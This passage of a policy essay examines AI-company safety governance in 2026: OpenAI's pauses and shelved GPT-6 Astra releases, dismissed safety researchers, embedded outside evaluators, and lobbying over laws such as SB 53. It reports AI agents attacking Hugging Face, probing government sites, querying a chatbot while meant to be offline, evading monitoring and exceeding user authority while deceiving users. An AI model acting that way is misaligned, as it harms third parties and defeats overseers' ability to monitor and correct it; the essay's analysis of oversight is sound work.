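Only the first clearly came before any public exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure while using the model, so the company cut off their access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Nobody outside the company had complained. The only source for this is OpenAI, which published the account on the day it found evidence linking its models to the Hugging Face attack. The next day it disclosed that safeguards of this kind had been off during the test that led to the attack.

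The two-week pause is harder to classify, but the Hugging Face incident looks like the more important cause. In its statement, OpenAI listed the incident first among two reasons for slowing down and said it had stopped some research use of its models immediately after the attack. The other reason was the evidence about Astra, which only arrived in August, after the pause had started. According to Fortune, however, OpenAI told reporters on the day it published the statement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

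It is hard to tell whether publicity also mattered, because OpenAI announced its role only a day after discovering it. The closest comparison is with May and June, when staff saw signs of the same problem, the public knew nothing and the tests continued. But those signs were much less alarming than an attack on another company, so the comparison can't establish what OpenAI would have done if the attack had stayed secret.

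The delay to Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since outsiders couldn't have known how capable the unreleased model was. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just 27 days after slowing it down, initially only to businesses, and announced that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI strengthened its security in the meantime. It also admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the company's monitoring when testers told it to try. OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out one kind of unauthorised attack in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

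The second training pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent that was supposed to be offline sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Unless this alert had a lower priority, staff missed that target.

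KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. An outside group, Transluce, had also published evidence of other attempted attacks that week. OpenAI probably stopped the work before the public knew about the 20 September incident, but under intense scrutiny. It resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to attack its new defences and fixing the flaws they found. OpenAI had said it would not resume until it was confident in its safeguards, and again only OpenAI judged whether it had met that condition.

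OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company shelved the model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authority or telling users what it had done. OpenAI had less to lose by withholding the model than it would have had a month earlier, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the year's incidents happened during internal testing.

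Developers have sometimes shown restraint without being prompted by a scandal. ITPro reports that OpenAI at first withheld an early GPT model in 2019 as too dangerous, and that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved organisations. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she thinks what matters is whether a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because it has to.

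### How scandals bias the record

Most of these episodes are known because something went wrong in public. The record therefore omits companies that skipped a test and suffered no harm, as well as companies that quietly postponed a launch to finish testing, and nobody knows which is more common.

Scandals also prompt people to look for earlier warnings, and journalists found some after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and staff object to 30 of them. Three of those 30 lead to an incident, as does one of the other 70. A journalist who investigates the four incidents will find ignored warnings before three of them, but will miss the 27 warnings that no incident followed. Executives who heard all 30 may have learned to discount them. The warnings were still worth heeding, because a test that drew one was seven times as likely to lead to an incident as a test that didn't.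 Without knowing how many warnings OpenAI received and how many tests it ran, we can't tell from the emails how reckless its executives were.

OpenAI features most prominently in these cases for reasons that may have little to do with its conduct. It had the most notorious incident, which led it to search its records, and the search uncovered more incidents. A rival that searched less thoroughly would look safer. If companies expect to suffer for what they find, they have a reason not to search. A regulator could reduce this bias by choosing launches at random from every developer and examining their testing records, including launches with no known problems.

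## Employees and outside evaluators: who can see and who can speak

A regulator examining a launch needs to know which records to ask for. Staff know which records exist, and outside evaluators can study them if the company grants access. The detection probability p in the deterrence inequality therefore depends largely on these two groups. A company can lower p without lying to anyone, by making staff afraid to talk or by limiting what evaluators see and publish.

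### What employees know and why few of them speak

Employees can see things that no test of a model would reveal, such as who decided to shorten a test or whether an executive read a warning. Two OpenAI employees could describe the warnings before the July 2026 attack because they had sent them. But most employees see only part of a company. An engineer who hears that managers rejected a safeguard may not know that another team had proposed a better one. Testimony is therefore most reliable about events the witness took part in, especially when a document supports it, and least reliable about other people's motives.

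The employees who speak publicly may not be typical. They probably worry more about AI than their colleagues, and many have already left, sometimes on bad terms. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a call to pace AI development. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The rest may have disagreed, or agreed but feared for their jobs. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues is also much safer than accusing one's own manager.

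Equity discourages disclosure even when nobody retaliates. If an engineer owns $5 million of company shares and a disclosure would cut the share price by 4%, speaking up would cost the engineer $200,000 and mostly benefit strangers. An employee with that much at stake may also find it easier to believe that a worrying test result is a false alarm.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI had more direct financial leverage over people who left. It asked them to sign agreements not to disparage the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Altman later said OpenAI had removed clauses requiring silence and allowing the company to revoke stock options already granted, The Decoder reported.

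Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Giving up the equity makes his criticism harder to dismiss as self-serving. It also suggests that the public heard less from people who couldn't afford to do the same.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" open letter with other current and former OpenAI employees. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. Several people still at OpenAI endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories asked companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal conduct,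 offer little help when dangerous conduct is legal.

### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. It protects employees who report a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the activities are legal. It also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the statute. A frontier developer may not punish employees for these reports or use a contract to prevent them, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

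These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a test, may have to rely on general employment law. The protections also apply only when an employee tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

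Company policies could fill some of these gaps, but in mid-2025 OpenAI was the only developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

### The dismissals of October 2026

About a week before 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the reasons they say they were given, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* includes part of Wang's reply.

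| Researcher | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
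| Jasmine Wang | Safety researcher who coined the term "pacing" | Accessed an executive's email | Had access from earlier work and could not get it removed; told an executive after opening a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

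OpenAI said a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covered and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

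OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, its recipients or the rules that the researchers broke, and the researchers have not proved that their safety work was the reason. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against critics. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who had handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company.

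All three worked on safety and had recently expressed alarm in public, which looks suspicious, but employees who deal with outside investigators also have more opportunities to break a rule about sharing information. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a normal reason for saying little, though it would also suit a company with weak grounds for a dismissal. Mowshowitz points out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him exactly which action led to his dismissal. Korbak's account of an unexplained dismissal therefore doesn't match how OpenAI handled at least one earlier case.

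Even if Balesni and Korbak are right about why they lost their jobs, SB 53 may not have protected their conversations with METR, because the law does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Korbak's warnings inside the company are more likely to have been protected, if he made them to people with authority to act and they concerned a catastrophic risk.

Reports of the effect on other employees come mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC (2026). He was in a position to hear this, but frightened colleagues were probably more likely than contented ones to contact him. Nobody has published a survey of staff, and fear would make one hard to interpret. Still, the dismissals probably had some effect, since staff could see that three colleagues had lost their jobs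 but not exactly what those colleagues had done wrong. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

### How evaluators depend on the companies they test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This is sensible technical advice, but it lets the company being tested choose the timing and depth.

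Outside evaluators can have very little time to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but got four. It reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported this case, and another research group told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common. The public knows about the lost day because SecureBio disclosed it, and a less candid evaluator could have published the same results without mentioning it.

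Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC. But it has disclosed that free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Donors can't provide access to those models. METR also shares a building with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so it would be hard to find many experts without such ties.

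A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can let the contract expire rather than cancel it, then invite a different evaluator next time. If evaluators expect this, they may soften their reports without being asked.

Publication rights were in dispute until shortly before OpenAI signed its new agreements. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

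### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before release, so testing only the finished model could not have caught it.

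The agreements differ considerably. The details below come from OpenAI's descriptions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Question or task | Scale | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Two public reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
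| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? A test of its monitoring is also planned | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI says assessors will report publicly |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December | Public report, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do models' inner workings show about faults during training? | No fixed period announced | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

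Goodfire acts more like a technical consultant than an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that a developer has tried to buy, and that mainly helps the developer's engineers, is a weak substitute for an outside check, though Goodfire's work may be excellent.

The assessors OpenAI chose included METR and Transluce, which had both published unwelcome findings about its agents. Excluding them after that summer's events would have looked bad, but OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit them.

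OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

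The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. An internal-only model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board's committee, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public. The committee could act on the warning, but other potential victims would not hear about it from Transluce.

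Staff interviews also come with conditions. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This gives staff the clear rule that the dismissed researchers wanted, but an employee outside the approved group can't confide in Apollo without the company finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, though this is less useful when they don't know who has the important information.

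Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that managers ignored an emailed warning in May. If Apollo can't find the email and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not that it was a warning. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours, and a confirmation is better evidence than an anonymous remark. A false confirmation about catastrophic risk might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

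Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. Transluce wrote that its access was not "employee-like". OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are far longer than the six days METR and Redwood's team spent on site after the July attack, so the agreements are an improvement, though they fall short of what Altman promised.

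Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating with OpenAI for better access while writing a report on it.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff are to have employee-like access, which would go further than OpenAI's agreements. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have a large commercial partnership. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging report from Faculty could therefore hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make.

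Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots in which METR and other non-profits would use their own funds. Once Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditors and developers applies, someone may have to decide whether a sales partnership counts as a financial interest.

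Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with decide what they conclude and publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides get to know each other. If Faculty counts as new, it would have the deepest access of any evaluator but less freedom to publish than one with shallower access, and Amodei's promise of no editorial control would not yet apply to it. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

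Outsiders can already publish findings that worry people. In November, a METR report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. The report covered work inside the company, which the public could hardly have assessed from released models.

### Secrecy that protects and secrecy that hides

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things from evaluators. An evaluator who learns how a developer trains its models could take the method to a rival, and a stolen model could do far more harm than a stolen document. Evaluators can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside partners.

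Some precautions that protect the company also weaken the audit. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing whether their employees should watch embedded evaluators at work, and whether evaluators should be barred from working at two developers at once. An observer might prevent theft, but would also discourage a nervous employee from speaking to the evaluator. A ban on working at two developers would keep secrets from passing between rivals, but it would leave fewer evaluators available in an already small field and make each one more dependent on a single company.

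Limits on what evaluators publish are usually easier to justify than limits on what they see. Evaluators who read a secret document can use it to reach a conclusion and publish only the conclusion, but if they never see the document, they may not know that their conclusion is wrong. Slack is a difficult case because it contains personal messages and legal advice, and a complete archive would be valuable to a thief. But OpenAI already supplies devices and workspace on its own premises, so it could allow supervised searches there without letting anyone take the archive away.

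The code behind a new training method is an obvious trade secret. The date an executive received a safety warning would not help a competitor build a better model, so hiding it mostly protects the executive. Other facts, such as how a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging the danger. OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it could sincerely give a commercial reason for removing an unfavourable finding that contains facts of this kind.

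OpenAI removed non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarised Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the edits left their main conclusions intact. Protecting trade secrets could explain removing information, but hardly changing the tone. If evaluators published a list of the edits a company had requested, with secret details blacked out, readers could see which edits protected information and which protected the company's image.

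## How companies and governments resist or reshape new rules

Few laws specify what an evaluator must be allowed to see, so developers can bargain with evaluators over access. Developers also influence what future laws will require. Resisting a rule before it applies is usually legal, and much of this resistance leaves public records. These records show what a company asked for much more clearly than why it asked.

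Some forms of influence leave no record. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry shapes rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen described direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described companies' control of the information that officials receive. The interviews show what well-placed people believe, not how often each method works, but they give reason to think that lobbying totals measure only part of the industry's influence.

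### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million equaled about 16 minutes of its revenue that quarter, so lobbying would be worth the money even if it had only a slim chance of improving a bill for the company.

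Lobbying filings list the subjects a company discussed but not the positions it took. OpenAI discussed safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies might need that protection to agree on a slower pace of development, but it could also shield agreements that only hurt customers. The rise in lobbying spending shows that companies expect rules that matter to them, but not whether they want those rules to be weaker.

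### Campaign groups

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

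The main battle for AI-linked committees was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. That was nearly 30% of its total spending on primaries, based on figures in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured rules it opposed. The method is meant to deter legislators, since one expensive defeat can frighten many others.

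Bores lost, but Public First had spent $15 million on his side, almost twice as much as his opponents spent, so money may not have decided the race. The win also led OpenAI employees to protest, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them held safe seats. Its money also did not reliably buy agreement. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

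The public record of this spending is also incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Bill amendments show more precisely what resistance achieves. In 2024, California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. A late version (*SB 1047*) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut their models down completely, according to Inside Global Tech. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

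Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and convened experts to advise on a new approach.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. In July, a committee added a requirement for outside audits over the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The comparison below draws mainly on two official analyses, California Assembly's *SB 1047* and California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

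| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Company must follow its own published rules | Company must follow its own published rules |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Depends on a model's training cost and computing power | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
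| Who can change the law's scope | A state agency, from 2027 | The Attorney General | The Legislature, with official advice |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Must check their customers | Must check their customers | No such duty |

For models that a company uses only internally, the late amendments also replaced public risk assessments with confidential summaries for the state. Ten months later, an internal prototype was the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, which made the change more significant than it had looked in 2025.

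It is unclear who asked for each cut. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's office and "stakeholders", according to a CalMatters transcript. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he complained that it covered only large models. That doesn't explain the cuts, because SB 53, which he signed, put its main duties on an even narrower group. A more likely explanation is that SB 53 asked companies to describe their precautions, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a release. Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and the experts' report in June 2025 partly met that demand.

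SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Cutting the audit requirement mostly delayed audits rather than defeating them. Illinois will require them from 2028, two years earlier than California would have, under a bill that OpenAI supported.

### Preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz and the industry kept pushing for preemption that autumn, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as defying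 voters in both Democratic and Republican states.

The moratorium on state rules would have removed them without putting federal ones in their place, so the wish for consistency can't fully explain it. Companies that operate nationwide do have a fair complaint about fifty different reporting forms, but a proposal to replace state audits with equally strong federal ones would be much better evidence of a wish for consistency.

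The push largely failed in Congress, and OpenAI changed tactics. In May, Bordelon (2026) reported in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the company was lobbying large states to pass similar laws that "the industry can live with". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", because Congress could later adopt the states' common standard. This approach can bring standards to states that had none, as in Illinois, but it also lets a company help write the template.

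### Subpoenas and threats to leave

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. According to Transformer, NBC News found that OpenAI had sent sweeping demands to more groups than the public knew, including the San Francisco Foundation, in an unsuccessful search for links to Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI also used his subpoena to request communications about SB 53.

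Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen called the subpoenas an attempt to bully critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer defended them, though another senior employee said that the one to Encode "doesn't seem great". Looking for a hidden funder is a legitimate aim in a lawsuit, but it is harder to justify questions about a bill that had little to do with the case on that ground. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but a small charity that has to pay lawyers may hesitate to oppose the next bill, and nobody would record its decision to stay silent.

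Threats to leave a jurisdiction are easy to make. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2025, Lehane boasted to Newsom that OpenAI had been the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice for AI models. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), contained only a mild version of the threat, a warning that liability rules could push small developers out of California.

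Threats to leave a jurisdiction are more credible from a startup than from a company with millions of local customers. To escape New York's law, for example, a developer would have to give up its customers in the state as well as move its head office.

### Voluntary promises in place of law

In his letter, Lehane mainly asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially ones involving classified information. That is true of some tests, but an agreement to let a federal agency test a model for national-security risks would not have replaced California's whistleblower protections, and the company could have negotiated the agreement's terms in private. California did not adopt the exemption.

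The White House Accord of September 2026 is a more ambiguous case. AI Central, a commentary newsletter, points out that the companies had spent that month calling for binding oversight, then signed a voluntary text that asked for less than any of them had demanded. It sees this as an attempt to write future law, since the Accord suggests that governments might later codify its steps. The companies may also have signed because nothing stronger was on offer from an administration that opposed binding rules. How they respond to stronger bills in 2027 will help distinguish the two explanations, because a company that cites the Accord as a reason to reject those bills is using it as a substitute for law.

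### The argument that oversight helps China

The argument from urgency is that Chinese developers will ignore American audit rules. If those rules slow American companies enough for a Chinese rival to overtake them, the most powerful AI system will be one that no American auditor has examined, and the Chinese government could gain a lasting advantage in war, espionage and trade. Any delay certainly loses time, and nobody can tell in advance which few months will decide the race, whereas a disaster caused by an unaudited American model is only a possibility. If that is right, a country that cares about safety should make sure it builds the most powerful system first.

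Lehane made part of this case to Newsom, comparing state AI rules to red tape for California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. Trump also made the case, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes.

How much an audit reduces a company's lead depends on whether training stops during the audit. Suppose an American company leads by six months and each audit delays a release by three weeks. If its engineers keep training the next model during the audit, its lead in released models shrinks once, to a little over five months, and then stays there. If all training stops during each audit, the lead disappears by the ninth model. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a much stronger argument against pauses in training than against audits that run alongside it. It is almost no argument against Illinois's annual audit, which doesn't delay releases.

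A developer can keep its lead through security as well as speed. A rival that steals its model's weights catches up at once, and an outside security check makes theft harder.

The remaining question is how bad it would be to lose the race compared with causing a disaster. Suppose that skipping oversight raises the American chance of finishing first from 80% to 90%, but also raises the risk that an American system causes a disaster from 15% to 20%. A Chinese system carries a 20% risk either way. Let a safe American win be worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe Chinese win *v*. Then:

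- skipping oversight is worth (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.8)*v* = 0.72 + 0.08*v*
- keeping oversight is worth (0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.8)*v* = 0.68 + 0.16*v*

Oversight is better if *v* is above one half, that is, if a safe Chinese win would be closer in value to a safe American one than to a disaster. If oversight cut the American risk to 10% instead of 15%, it would be at least as good as having no oversight for any *v* from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who cite China rarely say how much risk they would accept to win, even though their conclusion depends on it.

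The argument also depends on the assumption that China would never slow down in return. That may be correct, and a secret Chinese project would be hard to detect. But in the race models, a rival's pace can depend on what it sees others do, so if the United States refuses to slow down, it could help cause the race that this assumption describes.

OpenAI now gives much less weight to the argument from competition with China. In September 2026, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that strong safeguards were "not a concession against innovation" and called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane attributed the change to a jump in AI capabilities, and China was still in the race at the time.

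### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also press companies to weaken safeguards. Anthropic supplied models to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

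The Pentagon had a principled objection to Anthropic's terms, since elected governments make the laws of war and surveillance, and it is odd for a supplier to veto a lawful military operation. But a government that disagrees with a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The supply-chain label went further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Other developers could see that they too might lose business if they refused.

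The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, but it also matters for audits. The federal government would be both the inspector and a large customer, which adds to the pressure on officials to waive checks in an emergency. A company that has just lost a contract for keeping one limit may also hesitate to insist on another.

### Do large companies want regulation?

Critics of the industry sometimes complain of the opposite, that large developers want regulation because it will crush smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has called the companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central.

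Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million a year, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The larger company also already has a compliance department.

The revenue threshold in the state laws mostly spares small developers the cost of audits, and a startup in Illinois pays nothing for one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported exempting small developers, which suggests they aren't trying to use the rules to crush them. The threshold could still hurt a mid-sized company that is about to cross it, and customers may come to expect audits even from exempt companies. Rules about monitoring a model are also hard for open-weight developers to follow, since anyone can download their models.

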